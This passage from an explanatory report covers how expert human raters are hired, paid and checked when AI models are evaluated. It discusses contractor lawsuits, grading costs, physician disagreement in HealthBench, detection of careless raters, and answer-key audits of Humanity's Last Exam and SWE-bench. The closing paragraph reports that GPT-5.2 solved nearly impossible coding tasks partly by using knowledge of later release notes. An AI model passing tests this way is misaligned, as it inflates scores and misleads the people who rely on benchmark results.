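None of this shows how common such treatment is. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and 30 interviews cover a tiny part of the workforce. But the accounts match one another closely, and workers at different companies have made similar claims in court.

### Lawsuits over employment status

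Most of the lawsuits are about whether raters are employees or independent contractors. California gives employees, but not contractors, a right to a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of expenses. State law treats a worker as an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business doing the same kind of work.

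A lawyer with her own practice might meet the last condition. The second condition looks harder to meet for any company whose business is selling human judgements, no matter how distinguished the people making them are.

McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024, and the company agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle. The money would go to people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The court has given preliminary approval. Scale AI denies liability, and because the case never went to trial, no court has decided whether the workers were employees. Gazetteer SF describes another suit, in which a former full-time employee claimed that the company's tracking software ignored meetings and phone calls.

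Clarkson Law Firm, which represents McKinney, sued Surge AI in May 2025. The firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* page describes both this case and McKinney's. Surge workers claim that the company deliberately misclassified them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports their claim that this gave the company a "major windfall in labor costs." Mercor faced three class actions of the same kind within about six months, according to Dzieza.

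The minimum wage hardly matters for a doctor earning $180 an hour, but paid training and overtime could. If courts decide that these raters are employees, intermediaries will probably pass at least some of the cost on to their clients. They would also have a reason to keep smaller panels for longer, since having surplus raters waiting for work would no longer be almost free.

Raters have also sued Mercor over their personal data. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in April 2026, after a breach the previous month. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, Mercor strongly disputed the suits' "speculative claims". Meta paused its work with the company, which shows how a developer that relies on one intermediary can suddenly lose its supply of experts.

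### Does higher pay buy better ratings?

Intermediaries promote the idea that better-paid people produce better judgements. To test this, an evaluator would recruit equally qualified experts, assign them at random to different rates of pay and have them rate the same outputs. Neither the studies that compare experts with crowds nor the job-board data provide such a test. The best-paying platform for medicine advertises almost five times the pay of the worst-paying one, but the listings don't show whose doctors rate more accurately.

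Pay could affect ratings by changing who applies or how hard people work once hired. The first effect seems close to certain at the extremes, because few practising cardiologists will work for $20 an hour. It is less clear that a panel paid $180 an hour would be better than one paid $120. Higher pay may attract busier and more skilled specialists, but it also attracts more applicants who exaggerate their experience, and the evaluator then depends on screening to reject them.

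The little evidence available on raters' effort is about time more than money. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her target time for a difficult task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, when she began using chatbots to help her, against the rules. Higher hourly pay with the same deadline might not have changed that.

It is therefore reasonable to pay enough to recruit qualified people and to cover the time the job takes. The idea that paying more than this improves ratings is an assumption. An evaluator with money left over is more likely to benefit from running a pilot round or adding tasks to the test than from raising pay.

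### The cost of grading a model on GDPval

The cost of evaluating a model on GDPval can be estimated because Patwardhan and colleagues published both the number of comparisons, nine for each of the 220 tasks, and the time they took. At one hour each, a model's 1,980 comparisons would cost about $99,000 at $50 an hour, $198,000 at $100 and $297,000 at $150. These estimates are low because comparisons took more than an hour on average, and because they leave out the intermediary's margin, recruitment and project staff. Such extras can be substantial even in cheap studies. Gienapp and colleagues spent $3,673 on their crowd judgements, but only about $2,480 of this paid for the judgements they kept. The rest went on pilots, platform fees, tax and other expenses.

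Ranking several outputs at once is cheaper than comparing them in separate pairs, and GDPval's graders sometimes did this. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to read the request and its reference files, and another 20 minutes for each piece of work. Comparing one model's output with the professional's takes an hour, so three separate comparisons take three hours. Ranking three models' outputs and the professional's in one sitting takes 20 + 4 × 20 = 100 minutes, which cuts the time by 44%. The ranking also shows how the models compare with one another. But long sessions are tiring, and one misreading of the request can spoil all three comparisons.

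Another way to save money is to collect fewer ratings per task. Nine comparisons on the same task are worth less than nine on different tasks, because a model that is bad at booking golf-club accommodation will tend to lose all nine. The uncertainty in a win rate is roughly

standard error = √(B / n + W / (n × m))

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number of comparisons per task, B is how much the model's chance of winning varies between tasks, and W is how much results vary within a task.

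In an invented example, the variance between tasks (B) is 0.08 and the variance between comparisons on the same task (W) is 0.17. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons on each, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Cutting to three comparisons per task would raise it only to 2.5 points and save $132,000, if each comparison takes an hour and raters are paid $100 an hour. Spreading the original 1,980 comparisons over 660 tasks instead would reduce the error to 1.4 points.

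But creating tasks costs money too. GDPval's tasks took a professional about seven hours each, so the human work for another 440 would take around 3,080 hours, not counting the time to write the requests or review them. That could still be worthwhile for an evaluator who expects to test many models, because they can reuse the tasks but must pay for grading each time.

### The cost of building ClinConsensus

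The physicians who built ClinConsensus did most of their work before any model was run on the final test. Zheng and colleagues estimate that building it cost around RMB 1.6 million, or roughly $230,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. They stress that this is an order-of-magnitude figure, because the contracts are confidential. It covers writing, reviewing and revising the 2,500 cases and their criteria, but not the work of a separate group of 135 physicians who wrote and marked answers to set the scoring threshold.

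The physicians' hourly pay can be estimated from the time they spent. Easy cases took about 8 hours to write, medium ones 12 and hard ones 16:

900 × 8 + 800 × 12 + 800 × 16 = 29,600 hours

Review took another two to four hours per case, for a total of 34,600 to 39,600 hours. Dividing the RMB 1.6 million by those hours gives RMB 40 to 46 an hour, or about $6, less than half of what Gienapp and colleagues paid crowd workers. If outside firms took a share of the money, the physicians received less. The estimate could be far off, since the cost is approximate and the hours may be overstated. Some physicians may also have done part of the work during their salaried hours.

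The same number of hours would cost between $1.3 million and $7.1 million at the median rates advertised for medicine and nursing in December 2026, which ranged from $37 to $180 an hour. Not every evaluator can hire at the lower rates, because a test of American medical practice needs doctors who know American drugs, guidelines and insurance.

Once the criteria exist, an AI judge can mark a new model's answers for little more than the cost of computing time. Even at the Chinese price, building ClinConsensus cost slightly more than having experts grade a single model on GDPval at $100 an hour. An evaluator testing ten models would pay to build the benchmark only once, but would have to buy nearly 20,000 hours of expert time if experts did the grading instead.

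## How often do experts agree with one another?

Each extra rating costs money, so evaluators often buy only one or two per output. Whether that is enough depends on how often another expert would have given the same verdict. In three medical studies, two doctors who marked the same AI answer agreed about 77% to 84% of the time, though some of that agreement was due to chance. In the largest study, few disagreements arose from one doctor being stricter than another.

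### Physicians' marks in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of the health advice that AI models give. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians had made for the test. Each judgement was about whether an AI answer met a criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. The rate ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria about asking for context.

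Because most marks were passes, physicians would often agree by chance. Two physicians who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual disagreement rate is nearly two-thirds of that, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked what the marks varied with. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the marks is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of passes. Here it is about 0.18. Their statistical model divides this total in three steps:

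- If some physicians pass more than others, knowing who marked a case helps to predict the mark. This accounts for 0.0043 of the variance, or 2.4%.
- If some criteria are easier to meet than others, knowing the criterion helps too. This accounts for 0.0286, or 15.8%.
- The remaining 0.1477, or 81.8%, goes with neither.

Differences between individual physicians explain so little of the disagreement that removing unusual markers would barely reduce it. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven physicians whose marking was most out of line, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The criteria explain only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and they matter more for whether an answer passes than for whether physicians agree about it.

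Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as physicians' inconsistent reactions to particular cases, but it also includes real differences between cases, because their model has no term for the case itself. If one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, every physician will pass the first and fail the second, and that difference becomes part of the 81.8%.

The disagreement rate allows a rough separation. With two raters, the variance within a case is half the rate at which they disagree, so about 0.11, or 62% of the total. Taking off the physicians' 2.4% leaves about 60%:

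| Why marks vary | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some physicians pass more than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are easier to meet | 15.8% |
| Some answers meet the same criterion better than others | about 22% |
| Physicians react differently to the same case | about 60% |

Even the last row mixes different kinds of disagreement that the data can't separate. Exactly two physicians rated 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements are one vote against one. Such a split could mean that the profession is evenly divided, or that one physician holds a rare view or misread the answer. If 90% of all physicians would pass a case, two chosen at random will still split on it 18% of the time.

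A physician might also mark the same case differently on another day. No HealthBench physician marked a case twice, so nobody knows how often this would happen. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but this is a guess based on a different task.

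The form of the question can also change which items raters disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), graduate students rated AI replies one at a time and, on another occasion, compared the same replies in pairs. They agreed with one another about equally well both times, but mostly disagreed about different items. The overlap between the two sets of strongly disputed items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students weren't domain experts, but the result suggests that a split vote can depend on how the question is asked as well as on the answer being rated.

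### Missing context and middling answers

Physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty, if any, the user's question involved in 8,526 of the HealthBench cases. Raters disagreed on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the medicine was unsettled, but on 28.0% of those where the question was ambiguous or left out information that someone could have supplied.

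An odds ratio compares such rates. The odds of disagreement are the chance that raters disagree divided by the chance that they agree. These odds are 0.28 / 0.72 ≈ 0.39 with missing information and 0.132 / 0.868 ≈ 0.15 without uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. For unsettled medicine the ratio is 1.01, so the odds barely change.

One likely reason experts disagree is that they fill in missing facts differently. If someone asks whether to take ibuprofen for back pain without giving their age or medical history, one physician may picture a healthy thirty-year-old and pass a short "yes", while another pictures an older patient on blood thinners and fails it. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Mixed medical evidence need not divide raters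 in this way, because two physicians who both know the evidence is mixed can agree that a good answer should acknowledge it.

Evaluators can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing facts to the question, unless they want to test whether the model asks for them. The gain would probably be modest, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Questions with missing context may also differ from the others in other ways.

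Physicians also agreed less on middling answers. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases among answers that passed more than 94% of the time, compared with 38.5% among those that passed less than half the time. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement, and marks that are nearly all passes can't also be evenly split. A smaller effect remained when they left each case out of its own quality estimate.

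Physicians would plausibly disagree more about borderline answers than about clearly good or bad ones. If a patient has chest pain, an answer that tells them to call an ambulance clearly meets a criterion about urgency, and one that tells them to rest clearly fails it. Physicians could disagree about whether "See a doctor if it gets worse" meets the criterion, depending on how much urgency each one requires.

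The reanalysis found no sign that physicians agreed more when they marked cases in their own specialty, but it could easily have missed a real benefit from matching specialists to cases. The researchers didn't know the physicians' specialties and inferred them from the cases each had marked. On average, the most common specialty among a physician's cases accounted for only 42% of them.

### Other panels of doctors

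The two groups of physicians who marked answers for ClinConsensus, the Chinese medical test, also agreed on roughly 77% of their 82,500 shared decisions, which Zheng and colleagues report as an average macro-F1 of 0.772. But each group passed about half of the criteria, so random marking would have scored around 0.50, and the equivalent kappa is about 0.54. Agreement was still clearly better than in HealthBench, perhaps because many of the criteria were specific and written for a single case.

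Agreement depended on which model had written the answer. It was highest for DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.837, and lowest for Kimi K2.5, at 0.706. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreement fell below 0.6 on about 28% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the top three models. The disputes were often about whether general advice met a specific criterion. Agreement measured on one model's answers therefore may not hold for another's.

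The German test MedQADE comes much closer to having an answer key. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took fill-in-the-gap questions from medical students' flashcards. Five AI models supplied the missing word or short term, and physicians who could see a reference answer marked each response correct or incorrect. Ten physicians marked the same 200 questions without discussing them. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.612.

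Even short factual answers leave room for judgement. For example, the instructions had to specify that "0" is not a sufficient answer to which blood group is the universal donor; the answer must be 0 negative. Physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise, and they did so more often on hard questions. The agreement figures exclude those abstentions, so they may somewhat overstate agreement. The same ten physicians barely agreed on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.208.

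Psychiatrists agreed far less when they rated broader qualities. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies about mental health on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, using a scale from 1 to 5. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was only 0.27, even after a 90-minute session of practice and discussion. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide.

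Scores in this study depended heavily on who was rating. One psychiatrist gave replies an average of 3.8 out of 5 for being clear about the AI's limits, while another gave them 2.1. The stricter one gave 92% of replies a 2, and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, and scoring a broad quality from 1 to 5 probably leaves more room for such differences than HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria do, though three psychiatrists are too few to show how common the problem is.

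Differences in strictness matter less when the aim is to rank systems. Reviewers' scores in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) had an alpha of only 0.443, but the reviewers largely agreed on which systems were better. The strict psychiatrist's marks were nearly all the same, so they would not help even with ranking.

### What more raters can fix

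The Spearman–Brown formula applies to experts as it does to crowd workers. Narayanan puts the reliability (r) of one SummEval expert's ratings of relevance at about 0.45. For the average of all three experts (k = 3), the formula gives

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = (3 × 0.45) / (1 + 2 × 0.45) = 1.35 / 1.90 ≈ 0.71

Evaluators can also turn the formula round to find how many raters they need for a target reliability R:

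k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawings, chose its number of raters in this way, with a target of 0.75. At r = 0.45, reaching 0.75 requires four raters and reaching 0.90 requires eleven. For ratings as inconsistent as the psychiatrists', the same targets require nine and twenty-five. At professional rates, raising r with a clearer criterion may well be cheaper than hiring more raters.

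A larger panel can't make up for asking the wrong question. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether answers are safe but asks pharmacists to rate how thorough the answers are. If thoroughness correlates with safety at 0.5, scores from one pharmacist with a reliability of 0.45 correlate with safety at 0.5 × √0.45, or about 0.34. Averaging three pharmacists' scores raises this to 0.42. Even a thousand pharmacists would leave it just under the upper limit of 0.50.

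### Handling disagreement

A majority vote is cheap and lets raters work alone, so none of them defers to a colleague. It removes occasional slips but needs more than two raters to break a tie. Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each of the other 3,600 MedQADE questions and called on the tenth only when at least one answer had no majority. The extra vote settled 2,537 of the 2,770 undecided answers, or 91.6%. This saved physicians a great deal of time, but one person's vote decided about 14% of the 18,000 labels. Someone who sees only the final labels can't tell those answers from the ones on which the first two physicians agreed.

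In adjudication, another rater reviews the dispute and decides it. The adjudicator can side with a minority rater who has better reasons, such as one who noticed a drug interaction that two others missed. The adjudicator can also explain the decision so that later raters treat similar cases alike. But the final labels then reflect one person's habits. Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication assumes there is a right answer. An adjudicator could have settled whether a reply mentioned that it came from an AI, but a ruling on whether the reply had to mention this would have imposed one psychiatrist's standard on the other.

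Discussion can clear up misreadings that a vote would hide, but it can also lead raters to agree out of deference. Jafari and colleagues argue that longer discussion would have made their psychiatrists conform without resolving anything. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers didn't try longer discussion, and a clearer rule about disclaimers might have removed the largest gap.

The remaining option is to report the spread of ratings, so that readers can see which scores are contested and developers can send the most disputed kinds of output for closer human review. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, so that readers can see which approach led to which marks. Reporting the spread costs more, because two raters can only agree or disagree, and a useful measure of spread requires a larger panel. The spread also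 doesn't show whether raters in the minority disagreed on principle or were careless.

The best way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. A vote is adequate for random slips, adjudication suits questions of fact, and differences in professional values belong in the published results. Whichever method they use, evaluators can keep and publish the individual ratings at little extra cost. Borgohain and Mariathas could study disagreement in HealthBench only because its data included each physician's ratings.

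### How agreement limits an AI judge's score

Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing its marks with those of experts. If the experts disagree, even an ideal judge can't match them all, but the highest agreement it can reach with them isn't the same as the rate at which they agree with one another.

Physicians agreed with each other on 77.5% of HealthBench cases. Suppose for simplicity that two physicians rated each case. A judge that matched both physicians whenever they agreed, and one of them whenever they disagreed, would match about 89% of the individual marks (77.5% plus half of the remaining 22.5%). It could therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without having more medical knowledge than they do.

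HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this score mainly to disagreement among the physicians. On the pooled figures, two physicians would score roughly 0.68 against each other, and a judge with perfect hindsight would score about 0.86. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would, but it probably still had room to improve. The realistic limit is below 0.86 because no judge can predict a physician's random errors.

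When developers compare an AI judge with the average of a panel, the highest correlation the judge can reach is the square root of the panel's reliability. For the three summary experts, that is √0.71, or about 0.84. A judge might reach 0.75 against their average, while one expert's scores correlate with another's at 0.45. This would not make the judge better than the experts, because the average is a steadier target than one person's ratings. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns against the same misreading in its own comparison of AI judges with the average of two experts.

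A fair comparison between AI judges and experts holds out each expert in turn and measures how well that person agrees with the rest of the panel. In MedQADE, single physicians had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine, compared with 0.612 between pairs of physicians. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the panel's majority, which is slightly below the score for single physicians but would look better than a physician's if compared with the pairwise figure.

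In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to AI judges of software work. The human raters included students and volunteers. An AI judge of code readability had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine students, who had an alpha of 0.23 among themselves. A held-out student had an alpha of 0.40 with the median of the others, but the difference between the judge and the held-out student was not statistically significant with 124 pieces of code.

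Disagreement among human raters also doesn't explain every low score for AI judges. He et al. looked separately at summaries of computer code that all three human raters had given the same mark for content. Five newer AI judges, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 with those unanimous marks.

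## How are careless, mistaken or fraudulent ratings caught?

Competent experts often disagree, so an unusual rating isn't proof of bad work. Evaluators use several checks to find careless, mistaken or dishonest raters, though each misses some. They plant items with known answers, repeat items, log working time, ask for written reasons and have other experts review some of the work.

There are few figures on how often experts rush, let their standards drift or cheat, and the best data on secret AI use come from crowd workers. Honest mistakes are better documented. Audits of two well-known tests, one written by experts and one screened by them, suggest that at least 15% of the items were faulty.

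### Check items

Evaluators mix check items, which have a known correct rating, in with the ordinary work. A pharmacist grading chatbot answers might be given one that recommends ten times the safe dose of a common drug. If she passes it, she either didn't read it or doesn't know the drug.

Suppose a rater gets ten check items and needs eight right. If the rater's chance of getting each one right is p, the chance of passing is

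45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)² + 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰

For a rater who is right 90% of the time, this is 0.19 + 0.39 + 0.35 = 0.93. One who is right 70% of the time still passes 38% of the time. More items separate the two better, but mistakes in the answer key undo much of the benefit:

| Rater's accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 | Passes with 8 of 10 if two answers in the key are wrong |
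|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 98% | 50% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% | 19% |

The last column assumes a choice between two ratings, so that a rater who is right about a wrongly keyed item loses the mark.

Ten check items are enough to catch someone who guesses between pass and fail, since a guesser would get at least eight right only about 5% of the time. Separating good raters from mediocre ones takes many more, which is expensive when the raters are experts. At an hour per item and $100 an hour, forty check items cost $4,000 per rater before the rater produces any useful ratings.

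Check items also need undisputed answers, so they tend to be easier than the rest of the work. A rater can do well on them and still do badly on borderline cases. Raters who talk to each other can learn to recognise the planted items, especially if the evaluator reuses them.

### Haste and drift

Flat fees and tight deadlines encourage raters to hurry, and irregular work encourages them to keep going when tired. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the woman whose first Mercor project was cancelled started her next one the evening the offer came and worked until she had to sleep.

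Time logs are better for choosing which ratings to check again than for rejecting them outright. A lawyer who spent 90 seconds on a twenty-page contract may have been careless, or may have seen a fatal mistake in the first paragraph. The log also can't show whether someone who left the page open for an hour was reading it.

Written reasons are more informative. A grader who writes that a tax memo applies last year's threshold has clearly read the memo, and another accountant can check the claim. But reasons take time to write and read, and a chatbot can produce plausible ones in seconds.

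Drift is a gradual change in a rater's standard, as when someone who has read a hundred weak answers starts to pass mediocre ones. Suppose two models are equally good, and a doctor would pass 50% of either model's answers in her first week but 60% in her fourth. If she grades one model's answers in the first week and the other's in the fourth, the second model will look ten percentage points better. Putting the answers in random order keeps drift from favouring either model, even if nobody notices the drift.

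An evaluator can check for drift by showing raters some of the same items again a few weeks later. The raters may remember the items, though, and repeated items measure only consistency, so they won't catch someone who has misread a criterion from the start and gives the same wrong rating twice.

### Second reviews and senior audits

A second expert can catch a rater's consistent misreading, unless both experts share it. The second expert should preferably rate the item before seeing the first rating, because approving a colleague's judgement is easier than redoing it. Rating every item twice roughly doubles the cost, so many evaluators will want to review only a sample.

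In a senior audit, an experienced member of the profession marks a random sample of each rater's work again. If 5% of a rater's judgements contain a serious mistake, an audit of 20 judgements has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Audits are good for finding raters who make many mistakes, but most of the individual mistakes stay in the data.

### False identity

Expert accounts are worth money, so people have a reason to invent qualifications or borrow a qualified person's account. There seem to be no reliable public figures on how common either practice is among expert raters.

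Mercor made the woman in the Chinese article pass a background check before she started. An evaluator can also look up a doctor or lawyer in a public register, but this proves only that a person with that name holds a licence. A qualified person could also pass the interview and then hand the work to someone else.

Evaluators also need a check during the project. They could ask a rater to explain a few recent judgements in a short video call, which would test whether the rater did the work and understands it. Sudden changes in working hours, writing style or accuracy can suggest that someone else is using an account, though a new kind of task or a bad week could also cause them.

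### Raters who have an AI do the work

The first good estimates of secret AI use came from a study of crowd workers. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT. The detector attributed 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries to AI, depending on how certain it was required to be. Keystroke logs gave some support to these results, since the detector classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

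The same summer, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested ways to prevent the practice in a larger study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They randomly assigned 720 workers on another platform, Prolific, to nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used AI. When the researchers asked workers directly not to use it and showed the abstract as an image so that the text couldn't be copied, the estimate fell to 15.9%. The researchers also identified 31 workers who had used AI from near-certain signs, such as finishing impossibly fast, but only 11 of them admitted it when asked afterwards.

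These numbers are out of date, and they concern writing rather than rating. Any current chatbot can read a screenshot, so showing text as an image is no longer much of an obstacle to using one. Ratings are also harder to police than summaries, because a click on "the first answer is better" contains no writing for a detector to analyse.

There are reported cases of better-qualified workers using AI to do their work, but no estimate of how common this is. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their jobs for it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had used AI on evaluation tasks, and internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. Shorter deadlines may be one cause,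 since the retail specialist told Dzieza that she turned to chatbots as hers shrank. Experts can presumably pass off a chatbot's work more convincingly than crowd workers can, because they know the subject.

Raters' use of AI is especially harmful when a developer uses the ratings to test an AI judge. Suppose the judge agrees with genuine expert ratings 75% of the time, but 30% of the "expert" ratings secretly come from the same model as the judge and always match its ratings. The developer will measure agreement of 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 100% = 82.5% instead of 75%.

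### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Statistical models can pick out weak raters without any check items. The best known dates from 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. It needs several ratings per item and works in rounds:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with those guesses to estimate how often that rater wrongly passes or wrongly fails an item.
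3. Work out the verdicts again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate rater fails an answer and the other two pass it. If good and bad answers are equally common, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- the answer is bad: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
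- the answer is good: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The answer is therefore bad with a probability of 0.144 / 0.180, or 80%, although a majority vote would have passed it.

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If two of three raters secretly use the same chatbot, they will agree with each other constantly, so the method will rate them as accurate and give less weight to the rater who did the work. It also treats a minority standard as error, so it would have marked down the psychiatrist who insisted on explicit disclaimers. It works poorly when most items have only two ratings, as in HealthBench, because a split leaves no majority to start from.

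### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

All these methods depend on somebody knowing the right answer, or on most raters being right most of the time. Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of whether experts can write a reliable answer key. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes the exam's 2,500 questions, most of them from professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

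Each question was first tested on several leading models. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and these went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the field. The organisers did not expect the reviewers to check every worked solution in full.

In 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White of FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, they ran 321 text-only questions through an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and also used independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29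 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as 29% and reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

The exam's makers replied with lower numbers. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions, revised the test, and repeated the exercise with another 200. Auditors, organisers and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. This gave an estimated "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the whole public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. That rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

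They also argued that the literature is an imperfect guide. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper that settled a question. Some answers came from contributors' own laboratory experience, which nobody can look up, and some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option.

The first point is strong and probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The second can support either side, because an answer that only its author can confirm may be true but is a poor basis for marking anyone else. The makers' procedure may also undercount errors, since the question writers helped decide whether their own questions were wrong. Even if the error rate is 15.4%, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

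Later checks found similar problems elsewhere in the exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, AI models and a final internal review at Alibaba. It accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain.

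Far fewer than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, because many of the faults were in the worked solutions or the notation, and about half of the answers to the questions that failed the first check were valid. Most of the faulty answers, though, were simply incorrect. One computer science question concerned a technique in which one language model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model would accept if both were the same model. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, but the official answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that the two steps use different computing routines, which give slightly different numbers.

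Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues found and repaired the faults partly by using models' attempts at the questions.

### The screening of SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden automated tests check each fix. OpenAI hired 93 developers to rate 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, rather than the AI systems' fixes, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The developers first had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand.

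Three developers independently graded each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: a description too vague to work from, and tests that would reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 for either fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

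The harshest-grade rule discards some good tasks to avoid keeping bad ones. If each of three developers wrongly flags 10% of good tasks, together they will remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). If each has a 60% chance of spotting a real fault, all three will miss it only 6% of the time (0.4³). Both figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently.

The raters who screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, apparently missed many faults. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve those 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. That is about 16% of the whole test, even if the other 362 tasks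 were all sound.

Most of the faults were of the kinds that the developers had looked for in 2024. In one task, the hidden tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one. An unfair test is easier to spot after a good fix has failed it, because it is hard to imagine every valid fix in advance.

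Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had described the screened test's error rate as relatively low. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures. But its examples are specific enough for any programmer to check, and some of the faults had made its models look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by using knowledge of the software's later release notes.

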